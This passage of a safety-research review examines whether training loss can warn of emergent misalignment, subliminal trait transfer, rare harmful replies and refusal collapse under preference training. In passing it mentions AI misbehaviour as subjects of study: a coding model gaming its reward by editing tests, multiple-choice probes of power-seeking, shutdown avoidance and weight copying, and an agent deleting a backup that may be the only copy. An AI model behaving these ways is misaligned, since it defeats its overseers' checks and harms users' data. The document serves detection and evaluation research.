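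A filter that examines only responses cannot distinguish the educational control from the other insecure dataset. Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the responses in the two datasets are identical, so only the requests can explain why one makes a model misaligned and the other doesn't. Giordani measured the per-token losses of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on this code. The loss patterns were similar for examples from the same dataset, and unrelated or opposite for examples from different datasets.

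Giordani interprets this as a sign that the model picks up the intent behind a request. That may be right, but the analysis subtracts a mean from the loss patterns before comparing them. If it subtracted the same mean from both datasets, any consistent difference between them, even a trivial one in how the requests are worded, would put the two groups on opposite sides of that mean. The opposite patterns would then be weak evidence that the model picks up intent.

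Loss can reveal emergent misalignment when researchers measure it on misaligned answers. Giordani tested an answer from the original study in which the model says it wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The aligned model gave this answer a much lower probability than the base model or the model fine-tuned on insecure code did. The gap widened as the answer became more unethical, so a researcher who looked only at the first few tokens would have missed much of it.

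*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested more answers, using three misaligned models fine-tuned on different subjects. It paired misaligned answers with aligned ones and measured how far fine-tuning shifted the relative log-likelihood towards the misaligned answer. A positive shift means that the misaligned answer's loss fell relative to the aligned answer's.

| Fine-tuning subject | Misaligned replies (%) | Mean shift, 50 discovery pairs | Mean shift, 10 validation pairs |
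|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8 | 0.448 | 0.290 |
| Finance | 34.5 | 0.470 | 0.296 |
| Sport | 27.3 | 0.412 | 0.290 |

The shift was positive for nine of the ten validation pairs in every model, so the measure detected that all three had changed, but it was much worse at showing how much they had changed. The finance model gave misaligned replies noticeably more often than the other two, yet its validation shift was almost the same as theirs. The misaligned answers in the validation pairs also came from the medical model, so someone had to find misaligned behaviour by sampling before they could measure its loss.

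### Whether training loss gives a warning

The loss on the fine-tuning data can predict how far misalignment spreads, at least when the data is known to be bad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. They had other models rate the alignment of its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100. Runs with a lower final loss on the financial data had lower alignment scores. The correlation between loss and score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, but only 0.51 on 200 general questions.

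They also looked for a run that had learned the financial advice well without becoming broadly misaligned. On the 320 questions, no run scored more than 1.5 points higher on alignment than a run with higher loss. With only 24 questions, the largest such difference was 16 points, so a small test could easily make a training schedule look safe when it isn't.

In most of the experiments, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell. If that relationship held exactly, a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 nats would increase misalignment as much as a drop from 1.6 to 0.8. Behaviour could therefore change substantially near the end of training, even when the loss curve looks nearly flat.

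This may be why stopping training early helps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the target task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early avoids misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both in families above 200 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues produced it in 32-billion-parameter models, so smaller models may also be at risk. Differences in training data and evaluation could explain much of the disagreement.

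A misaligned model can even have the lower training loss. *Follow the Gradient* compared a broadly misaligned solution to a fine-tuning task with one confined to the task, and found that the broad solution had lower loss and was more stable. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore choose the more dangerous one. Comparing final losses on the insecure and educational versions of the code would also be useful, because the target text is the same but only the insecure version causes misalignment.

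A falling loss also doesn't show whether the data is harmful. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from a chemistry forum, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. This resembles the damage that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does to refusals. A developer watching only the loss on the upvoted answers would think the model was simply learning good chemistry.

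Even a well-chosen set of misaligned answers can miss other kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds in 8 open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. An average loss over all misaligned answers would hide such differences too.

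### Traits passed on through numbers

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike harmful code, it has nothing visibly wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that contains no reference to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues sequences of random numbers. Software discards any output containing more than numbers and separators. A "student" copy of the model, which never sees the instruction, then trains on the numbers and sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

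Nief and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. The table shows the percentage of the student's replies to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" that named the teacher's animal. The rank sets the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds to the model.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
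| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 |

The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank that differed between animals, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on context. The wolf student at rank 32 named wolves 50.4% of the time with Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present in training, and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The default prompt therefore acts somewhat like an accidental trigger, and a loss measured without it would miss most of the change.

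Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings. Their results support the claim that it is fragile, but LoRA is so widely used that an effect confined to it could still matter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found a more reliable version of the effect. The researchers shifted the teacher's internal activations in one direction instead of giving it an instruction. Students trained on the resulting data named cats about 20 times as often as the original model, under several LoRA settings. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the effect.

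These experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls, but they matter here because the loss on the numbers does not reveal what else the student is learning. The loss on "cat" as a favourite animal would reveal the change, but a developer would have no reason to measure that loss, or the loss for any other preference.

Comparing losses may still help. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the effect to "divergent tokens", where the teacher and student predict different numbers. Masking these tokens during fine-tuning eliminated the effect. A developer who knew the teacher's instruction could look for these tokens by comparing the loss on each number with and without the instruction.

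The instruction is normally secret, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to recover it approximately from the data. The method worked even on datasets that hardly changed the student's behaviour, as happened with two Llama-3 students. The numbers can therefore contain evidence of a trait the student hasn't acquired, so a suspicious dataset doesn't show that a model trained on it is unsafe.

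*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found another possible warning sign in the teacher. Over the pretraining of small Pythia models, a preference transferred better as the entropy of the teacher's first number fell. Entropy is the average loss a model would have on tokens sampled from its own predictions, so lower entropy means the teacher's choice of number was more predictable. Many things change during pretraining, so this correlation doesn't show that lower entropy causes the transfer.

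Existing protection is limited. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that combines the predictions from several datasets for the same task, so that a trait present in only a minority of them doesn't show in the output. The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

### Rare harmful replies

Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of replying harmfully to each request, and otherwise always gives the same refusal. A test that samples one reply to each of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding no harmful replies. Over 10 million requests, the model would give 100 harmful replies on average.

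The loss on the refusal is about 0.00001 nats. Making the model ten times safer would lower it to 0.000001, a change too small to see on an ordinary loss curve. The loss on a specific harmful reply is easier to measure, but as explained above, a high loss on one reply puts no upper limit on the total risk.

Risk also varies between requests. Jones and colleagues write $p_i$ for the probability that request $i$ produces the unwanted behaviour. If the model replies once to each of $n$ requests, the probability that at least one reply shows it is

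$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few unusually risky requests can dominate this figure, but a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore use the highest probabilities in a small set of requests to forecast the highest in a large set. For a fixed harmful output, the summed loss is $-\log p_i$. Their method assumes that the lowest summed loss expected among $n$ requests falls as a power of $n$, and estimates the exponent from the ten riskiest requests in the small set.

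For instance, suppose the lowest loss is 40 nats among 100 requests and 20 among 10,000, halving with each hundredfold increase in requests. The forecast is then 10 nats for a million requests and 5 for 100 million. The highest probability rises from $4 \times 10^{-18}$ among 100 requests to 0.7% among 100 million. Counting harmful replies to the first 100 requests would almost certainly have given zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

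Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard distribution to all the losses, was too low 72% of the time.

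The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten, but not to certify that a model's risk falls below a precise limit. The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble the test requests. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would break that assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for the model might too.

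### Penalising harmful responses directly

A model can be trained to raise its loss on harmful responses. This reverses the push described earlier, so the harmful token's logit falls and every other logit rises. The logits of likelier tokens rise more, so most of the lost probability goes to tokens the model was already likely to produce.

A hypothetical model can start its response with one of three words. "Sure" and "Certainly" lead to harmful answers, and "I" leads to a refusal. Training penalises only a response that starts with "Sure", and each step changes the logits by exactly the size of the gradient.

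| Steps | "Sure" | "Certainly" | "I" | Loss on "Sure" (nats) | Harmful openings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.96 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 3.19 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 4.71 | 0.80 |

After four training steps, the loss on "Sure" has risen by 4 nats, but the model is exactly as likely to start a harmful answer as before. The training was meant to raise this loss, so anyone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the training had worked.

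The penalty also has no natural end point, because the push against a harmful response approaches its maximum as the response becomes less likely. The loss can rise without limit, and training keeps changing the shared weights even after the response has become practically impossible. Capping the loss would stop this. Penalising many differently worded harmful answers would leave fewer alternatives for the probability to move to, and training on a refusal at the same time does more, because it specifies where the probability should go.

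### When preference training lowers both probabilities

The preference-training objective depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the summed loss on a preferred refusal rises from 2 to 5 nats, while the loss on the rejected response rises from 3 to 10. The difference grows from 1 to 5, so the training loss falls even though the refusal becomes about 20 times less probable.

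*Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability, and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The researchers trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

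This happens because of how a model computes logits. A token's logit measures how well the token's vector matches the model's internal state. Training on the pair moves that state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and the subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common.

A toy example with two coordinates shows the effect. The first coordinate is negativity and the second is plainness, so that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of the difference between them, (−1, 1). The dot product with this direction is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes". The model moves away from "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains far more than "No" because the direction points towards less negative words.

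Two refusals of the same request are similar in much the same way, and training on such pairs caused the collapse in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals described above. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers add up the model's internal vectors over each response. If $a$ is the total for the preferred response and $b$ the total for the rejected one, the score is

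$$\langle a,b\rangle - \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

Pairs with higher scores are more likely to make the preferred response less probable. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding the ordinary loss on preferred responses to the objective also prevented it, but improved refusal rates less.

This failure is a good argument for measuring the loss on preferred refusals separately from the DPO loss. The loss on preferred refusals got worse while the DPO loss improved throughout, so a developer who logged both would have had a warning. Neither loss would have shown where the lost probability went, however. It could have gone to other refusals, which would be harmless, so finding out required sampling replies.

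### Reinforcement learning and agents

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

the average reward $r$ over responses $y$ that the model itself produces to a request $x$. There is no reference response, so there is no loss on reference text to follow. Training software may still display a quantity called "loss", but it depends on samples that change along with the model and isn't comparable to the losses discussed so far.

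A researcher can compute the loss on a fixed set of harmful responses before and after reinforcement learning, but the training can produce behaviour that no one thought to include in the set. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes the tests may learn to edit the tests. The loss on a set of weapon recipes wouldn't change, and nobody would have put the edited test file in the set beforehand.

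Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far the model can move. Qi and colleagues derive their constraint on opening tokens from an objective of this kind, with a separate penalty strength at each position. Such a penalty can slow a harmful change that nobody anticipated. But it also restricts useful changes, and a very rare behaviour can become much more common while the divergence stays small.

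With agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, harm can also depend on a whole sequence of actions. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. It lists the folders, finds that the largest is called "old_backup", and deletes it. Each of these commands is common in tutorials and probably has a low loss under any competent model. The deletion is harmless if another copy exists, but if not, the data is lost. The command's tokens are the same in both cases, so even a perfect predictor would give them the same loss unless the agent's context contained evidence of whether another copy exists.

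Token probabilities are more useful when the harmful choice is explicit. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, and varied the system prompt that described the model's job. They forecast the highest probability of the harmful option across tens of thousands of system prompts. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

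They warn that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. Jaipersaud and Creager address this doubt by comparing answer probabilities with freely generated actions. A developer would also have to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and inspect the final state of the files and accounts, because the text of each action may look fine.

### Loss as an early warning

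The main argument for using loss anyway is that it takes little compute. Scoring a fixed response requires a single pass through the model and no judge. To estimate the same kind of risk by sampling, Jones and colleagues generated 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, and up to 500 per request for substances where harmful replies were rare.

Loss is also continuous, so it can change while every sampled reply is still a refusal. It is fast enough to compute at every checkpoint, where a full behavioural evaluation would be too slow. A sensible set of texts would include refusals, harmful responses, and pairs of aligned and misaligned answers on subjects far from the fine-tuning data, with loss on the opening tokens reported separately. A sudden change in loss on any of these texts would be a reason to stop and test the model's behaviour.

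Developers also have to schedule behavioural tests independently of the losses, since a backdoor or an unexpected trait may leave all these losses unchanged. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends testing alignment at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end. Domingues and colleagues' results support scoring each kind of misbehaviour separately, and Nief and colleagues' results support repeating the questions with the system prompt used in fine-tuning. For rare behaviour, a developer can use loss to find the riskiest requests and devote most of the sampling to them.

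A developer can use records of past fine-tuning runs to measure how much weight to give the loss. The records would show how often the loss changed before the behaviour did, how often it changed for no important reason, and how often the behaviour changed without a change in the loss.
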